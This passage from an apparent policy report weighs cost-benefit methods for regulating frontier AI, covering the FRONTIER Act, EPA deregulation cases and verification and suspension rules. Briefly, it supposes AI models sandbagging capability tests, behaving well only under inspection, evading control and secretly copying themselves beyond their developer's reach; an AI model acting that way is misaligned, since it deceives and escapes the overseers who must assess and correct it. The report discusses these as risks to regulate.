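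Health groups sued in February, and a coalition of states and cities sued in March. In July, most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case because EPA had replaced its analysis of futility after the public comment period. By mid-August the judges had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a hostile account of the challengers' tactics. Health groups have also challenged EPA's September repeal of carbon limits for power plants, and *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit* (Steven Jones, 2026) reported no ruling by October 5.

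The courts may never reach the question of uncertain benefits. If EPA is right that it has no power to regulate these emissions, the size of the benefits makes no legal difference, and if it is wrong, judges could reject the repeal for that reason alone.

### Proof for costs and proof for benefits

In these decisions, EPA held benefits to a higher standard of proof than costs. A month after it refused to put a dollar value on soot, it advertised trillion-dollar savings that depend on decades of forecasts about cars and fuel. EPA was willing to publish conflicting results in that case, since one of its calculations showed that the repeal would cost the country billions.

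Benefits can be harder to estimate than costs. A company knows what it paid for a filter, but estimating the deaths the filter prevents requires air models and medical studies. That difference would justify a wider range for benefits, but not omitting them, and Farber notes that estimates of compliance costs are often wrong too. Gerrard (2026), in *Bad Faith Disregard of Benefits and Science in Federal Environmental Deregulation*, argues that the administration often cites uncertainty to justify disregarding benefits when it wants to weaken a rule.

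For the verification rule, an even-handed analysis would give a range for the cost, C, as well as for the probability, p. If the rule could cost from $500 million to $2 billion a year, because nobody knows how long verification would delay new models, the breakeven probability would be between 0.5% and 2%. The expert who estimates 5% would still support the rule at either end of that range, and the other two would still oppose it. An analyst who followed EPA's example would enter $1 billion in costs and nothing for the catastrophe, and the rule would fail whatever probabilities the experts gave.

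An administration that favoured regulation could use the same method. It could call the cost of delaying AI too speculative to estimate, leave it out, and approve almost any rule against catastrophe. A court that had let EPA value soot reductions at zero would find it hard to explain why treating the cost of delay as zero was arbitrary.

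## Applying the methods to frontier AI rules

As of early December 2026, no federal agency could issue the verification rule, because Congress has passed no law giving a regulator power over catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. Executive Order 14409 provides for government reviews of new models, but developers take part voluntarily.

### Where US rules stand

The binding rules so far come from states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law is the oldest, and how the state enforces it will affect AI governance well beyond California, as Ziosi points out in *Trust but Verify* (2026). In November, California officials proposed going further by having the state set baseline safety standards.

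The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor had wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face break-in, new language on containing models. On November 19 another sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service).

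The bill has competitors in both chambers. Trahan's summary came out on the same day as another House outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell has a framework, and senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill in September, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

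### A benefit test for each model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put into law a cost-benefit test for AI models as well as for rules. The largest developers it covers would have to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which in the July text means enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

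The test would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures reach the required level. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could license only verifiers whose plans were adequate to ensure that level. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed fell short, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

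A verifier therefore can't apply the test without taking a view on the disputed probability. Suppose a single model accounted for all the danger in the worked example and brought benefits of $10 billion a year. The three experts would put its expected harm at $10 million, $1 billion and $50 billion a year, so it would pass under the first two estimates and fail under the third. To pass under the third estimate, the developer would have to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 5% to below 1%, a reduction of more than 80%, whereas the verification rule in the example removes only 10% of the risk.

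Developers would choose their own verifiers and would have a reason to choose one that agreed with the most sceptical expert. Conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't prevent this, because a verifier can be honest, financially independent and very sceptical about AI catastrophe. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by requiring every verifier to use the same procedure for estimating probabilities and to report how its verdict would change under other credible estimates.

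The test also differs from the one in an impact analysis, where agencies consider whether an extra safeguard is worth its extra cost, because the bill's definition compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. For example, a model worth $100 billion a year with a 1% yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe would have an expected harm of $10 billion a year, so it would pass with no further safeguards. A $100 million safeguard that halved the danger would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm, but the definition wouldn't require the developer to adopt it.

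The answer also depends on what the model's benefits are compared with. If a safer rival could supply 95% of the same benefits, the dangerous model adds only $5 billion a year and fails the test. The definition doesn't specify whether to count the full $100 billion or the $5 billion. Judges would have to decide, since they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The probability also matters because the bill counts a catastrophic risk only if it is "foreseeable and material". A developer could argue that a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is immaterial, in which case there would be nothing to weigh against the benefits.

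### Three rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations: minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. All three would require public notice and comment.

The usual procedure takes longer than that. Two White House reviews of 90 days each and a 30-day comment period add up to 210 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. OIRA can finish its reviews before the limit, and agencies often miss statutory deadlines, but an analyst would still have only a few weeks for the impact analysis, which isn't enough time to choose, train and interview a panel of experts and publish their reasoning.

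It would be sensible to start the expert elicitation before Congress passes the bill, since the experts' reasoning would be useful under any of the competing proposals. The first analysis could also be provisional. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework regulations at least once a year, and the agency could replace weak estimates at each review.

### What a billion-dollar disaster can justify

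The bill sets a low threshold for a catastrophe. A single incident can qualify if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents only $1 billion disasters has to prevent one every year to break even. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even only if ten such disasters a year would happen without it. At the example's value of $10 million per death, fifty deaths count as a $500 million loss, so the rule would have to prevent two disasters of that size a year.

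| Loss in each disaster | Disasters needed without the verification rule for it to break even | Disasters needed without the reporting rule for it to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 a year | 2.5 a year |
| $10 billion | 1 a year | 1 every 4 years |
| $100 billion | 1 every 10 years | 1 every 40 years |
| $1 trillion | 1 every 100 years | 1 every 400 years |

No one in the forecasting surveys expects close to ten AI disasters a year. The 2026 expert panel's median forecast comes to about a 4% chance per year of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If each such event cost $1 billion, the verification rule would save $4 million a year.

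The case for a billion-dollar rule therefore depends on disasters hundreds of times larger than the statutory threshold. The threshold is still useful for deciding which incidents developers must report, because smaller incidents happen more often and regulators learn more from them. But an agency that used evidence about 50-death incidents to justify the verification rule would have to explain how often such incidents would grow into much larger disasters.

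### Models below the threshold

The verification rule can reduce only the risk from models it covers. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps, including any later fine-tuning. (The July text actually prints the figure as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 and would cover everything. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives it correctly.)

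That threshold may already be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms have raised capabilities faster than training compute alone would suggest, so a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside the bill.

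The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the bill lets the regulator only raise the threshold. The regulator must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and must allow for advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. If a model with that ability needs 4 × 10^26 operations today, one with the same ability will need only 10^26 in two years, and after that developers can build it without being covered.

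The gap can greatly raise the breakeven probability. Suppose verification would remove 10% of the risk if it covered every dangerous model, but covered models account for only half of the risk. Then r is 5%, and if the cost stays the same, the breakeven probability doubles to 2%. If covered models account for less than a fifth of the risk, even the expert who estimates 5% should oppose the rule. Costs would also fall if fewer models needed verification, but probably by a smaller proportion, since a developer needs much of the same staff and paperwork for one covered model as for several.

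Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can measure it before training ends and nobody has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. Congress could keep it and add a second way to trigger coverage, such as a score on specified capability tests. Models might then score below their ability on those tests, either because developers trained them to or on their own, so the regulator would need to change the tests often. A simpler fix would be to let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold as well as raise it.

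### How earlier AI analyses treated catastrophe

Governments have written impact analyses for AI rules before, and three prominent ones put no figure on catastrophe.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report quarterly on their training runs, safety tests and security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the dangers qualitatively, including help with weapons and models that evade human control. It estimated that reporting would take the affected companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule.

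A breakeven calculation would have strengthened that proposal. At an assumed $100 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $500,000 a year. If reporting removed 2% of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the rule would break even at a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. If reporting removed only 0.1%, the breakeven chance would be 1 in 2,000. The middle expert's estimate would justify the rule in either case.

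The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act dealt mainly with AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and it described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights largely in words. It did not cover the part of the law that deals most directly with catastrophe, the duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", because negotiators added those duties later. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

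California's privacy regulator did include large benefit figures in its 2024 analysis of proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion directly, and that savings from reduced cybercrime would grow from $1.5 billion in 2027 to about $66 billion in 2036. The growth rate is open to doubt, but the agency at least had a record of cybercrime losses to start from. It made no estimate for a catastrophe of the kind the FRONTIER Act describes.

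### Matching the method to the rule

The methods suit some rules better than others. A $50 million reporting rule, a $1 billion verification rule and an order to switch off a model differ in cost, in how easily officials can reverse them and in what officials learn from them.

Breakeven analysis is usually enough for reporting requirements, provided that the agency also counts the value of the information in the reports. Knowing which of the three experts is right would be worth about $630 million a year to an agency choosing between the verification rule and no rule. If a year of reports had even an 8% chance of settling the question, the expected value of that knowledge over the following year would cover the reports' $50 million cost, even if they prevented nothing directly.

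The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would supply some of that information. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, and the larger ones would also submit regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and the regulator's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The agency would have to find a way to put enough of the evidence in the public record to support its next rule.

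Independent verification costs more and depends more heavily on an unmeasured r, so it needs the full analysis, with structured elicitation, a map of which option is best at each probability, and a plan for revision. The agency could also measure part of r directly by giving licence applicants models with deliberately planted faults and counting how many they find. A verifier who missed most of them would be unlikely to do better with faults that nobody had planted. After licensing, the assessments the bill requires at least every six months would show how often verifiers find serious problems that developers had missed.

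Verifiers also have reason to list every conceivable deficiency, because having reported a problem in advance can protect their licence. The resulting false alarms could raise the cost of verification, so an analysis that assumes thorough verifiers when estimating r should include that cost in C.

Emergency suspension needs a different calculation. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes a provisional order of up to 45 days and a final order of up to 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The department would not have time for an impact analysis of each order, but it could work out in advance how strong the evidence would have to be to justify one.

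Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year. Suspending it for 45 days would cost about $12.3 billion, so an order certain to prevent the $1 trillion catastrophe would break even if the chance of catastrophe in those 45 days were about 1.2%. The three experts start with very different probabilities, so they would need different amounts of evidence to reach 1.2%.

| Expert's yearly estimate | Ordinary chance in 45 days | Increase needed to justify suspension |
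|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 800,000 | About 10,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 8,000 | About 100 times |
| 5% | About 0.6% | About twice |

An alarm that was 1,000 times more likely if a catastrophe was coming than if none was would persuade the second and third experts, but not the first. A suspicious test result might be only five or ten times more likely, and would persuade only the third. An order that only postponed the danger would be worth less, so officials should also ask what the developer could fix in 45 days.

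The July bill does none of this. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", without specifying how strong officials' evidence must be. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes both California's and Congress's proposals for the same reason, and recommends testing the shutdown procedure before relying on it. The department could publish examples of qualifying evidence, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control and concealing it. Examples would let officials respond to unforeseen risks while making it harder to suspend a company's model for political reasons.

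### An analysis an agency could defend

Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets the agency choose among the options in the worked example. An analysis that could pass both OIRA review and judicial review would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The agency describes the baseline, including state laws, voluntary reviews and precautions that developers would take anyway. If state reporting laws already removed 1.5% of the risk, a federal reporting rule that replaced them and removed 2% would add only 0.5%. It would break even at 1% instead of 0.25% if its extra cost were still $50 million. Where a rule mostly restates what a statute already requires, Circular A-4 tells the agency to measure from before the statute, since otherwise the rule would appear to do almost nothing.
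2. It lists the options: no rule, the reporting rule, verification of each developer's most capable model, full verification, and waiting for a specified piece of evidence. The narrower verification rule costs $500 million a year and removes 8% of the risk.
3. It defines the catastrophe precisely. The main case is an event caused by AI that kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion. The agency also shows the breakeven frequency for smaller and larger disasters, and reports American and foreign deaths separately.
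4. It gives the cost as a range. Full verification might cost from $500 million to $2 billion a year, mostly because nobody knows how long it would delay new models.
5. It breaks r into steps that people can dispute separately. Covered models might account for 80% of the risk, verifiers might find half of the dangerous faults that developers miss, and developers might fix a quarter of those in time. Multiplying the three gives 10%.
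6. It publishes each expert's probability with the reasons for it, and says what the expert assumed about future regulation. It reports the mean of 1.7% and the median of 0.1% side by side.
7. It compares all the options and shows which one is best under each set of assumptions.
8. It identifies who chose the weights or the decision rule, and why.
9. It commits to a date for review and to the evidence that would lead it to tighten, relax or repeal the rule.

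The seventh step makes the dispute over probability manageable. The choice depends only on how much weight the agency gives to the expert who estimates 5%, provided the two experts with lower estimates share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on the 5% estimate | Option with the greatest net benefit |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | No rule |
| 4% to 14% | Reporting rule |
| 14% to 49% | Verification of the most capable models only |
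| Above 49% | Full verification |

With equal weights, the narrower verification rule gains about $860 million a year, compared with $700 million for full verification and $290 million for reporting. It is also the choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is $0.5 billion a year, half that of full verification. An official who used maximin would choose full verification, and one who used the median estimate would issue no rule.

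The agency should then look for assumptions that overturn the result. The narrower rule would still be the best option under equal weights if verification cost twice as much, but full verification would overtake it if verification cost half as much. Coverage is a more serious weakness. If models covered by the law's compute threshold accounted for less than about 44% of the danger, and costs stayed the same, the reporting rule would become the best choice. "Most capable" would also have to mean most capable regardless of compute, because a rule limited to each developer's most capable model above 10^26 operations could miss the model it was written for.

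An agency that chose the narrower rule would have to explain why the 5% expert deserved between 14% and 49% of the weight, using the reasons published in step six. It would not have to prove that the expert was right. A critic could challenge those reasons, propose a different weight and find the result in the table. If the agency wrote only that the risk was "potentially catastrophic", a critic or a judge would have much less to examine.

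### The case against the cost-benefit frame

Many advocates of AI safety would not begin with this calculation. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and require independent audits. In its letter, the coalition described the catastrophic risk as substantial and called these measures a minimum, without asking for evidence that they were worth their cost.

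The frame is open to doubt partly because some of the dangers involve adversaries. Terrorists look for the model that nobody verified, and a misaligned model might learn to behave well under inspection, whereas a truck's brakes don't change because a regulator has tested them. The share of risk a rule removes would then shrink over time. If a verification rule removed 10% of the risk in its first year and that share halved every year, its breakeven probability would double every year, from 1% in the first year to 8% in the fourth. All three experts would want to repeal the rule by the fourth year. An analysis that used the first year's figure throughout would severely overstate the benefits.

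The technology also changes faster than agencies can write rules. Suppose the middle expert correctly puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 today and expects it to double every year. After four years it would be 1.6%, high enough for full verification to beat reporting. An agency that relied on today's estimate would reject a verification rule. If it waited for the estimate to rise before starting, the danger would keep growing while it wrote the rule.

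An analyst can answer both objections by replacing the fixed values of p and r with yearly ones. This makes the work harder and the answers less certain, but the agency needs to consider adaptation and growth whichever frame it uses, because a fixed safety standard can go out of date just as quickly as an estimate.

An irreversible loss is harder to deal with. Agencies ordinarily assume they can correct a bad estimate later, but a large enough catastrophe may make that impossible. Another problem is that, under the FRONTIER Act's test, benefits to a model's users and owners could outweigh a danger to people who never used it and never agreed to the risk. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face such dangers won't accept larger profits as a reason to impose them.

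US nuclear law partly follows this approach. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure "adequate protection" of the public without regard to cost, and may consider costs only when deciding whether to require more. Aviation regulators similarly require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Congress could set a comparable minimum safety standard for AI and reserve cost-benefit analysis for rules that go beyond it.

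Engineers can show that an aircraft meets its safety standard by testing parts and counting failures over millions of flights. A similar minimum standard for AI would have the same weakness as a reliability limit, because experts would disagree about whether any model met it. Regulators could avoid that dispute by requiring specific duties, such as securing a model's weights and testing it before release. They would still have to weigh costs and benefits to decide how much security and testing to require.

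### What a looser test would permit

People who want to keep the cost-benefit test worry that without it, an agency could justify a rule, however much it costs, by claiming that a danger is catastrophic and nobody can measure it. That claim supports a $50 million reporting rule, a $1 billion verification rule and a ban costing hundreds of billions equally well.

The claim that a danger is catastrophic and impossible to measure can also be used against regulation. An administration that wanted to repeal the verification rule could make the same claim about the risk that the rule would drive developers abroad or delay a defence against engineered pandemics. If the agency hadn't needed numbers to issue the rule, it would be hard to demand them for the repeal.

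Companies would use the same opening. Firms that sell verification would gain from stricter rules, and large developers might welcome requirements that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. Officials can't easily tell a sincere warning from a self-interested one, but they can at least ask every advocate how large p and r would have to be for their proposal to make sense. The adversaries, the speed of change and the size of the loss all make the answer less precise, but officials still need it.

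The standard of evidence could reasonably vary with the rule. For a low-cost reporting requirement that officials can repeal, a breakeven figure and some credible evidence that the danger exceeds it should be enough. For a verification requirement, the agency should publicly defend the weights it gives to the disputed probabilities. A long ban on the most capable models would need much stronger evidence, because it could delay medical advances and economic growth more than all other AI rules combined, and repealing it would not recover the lost years if the sceptics turned out to be right.
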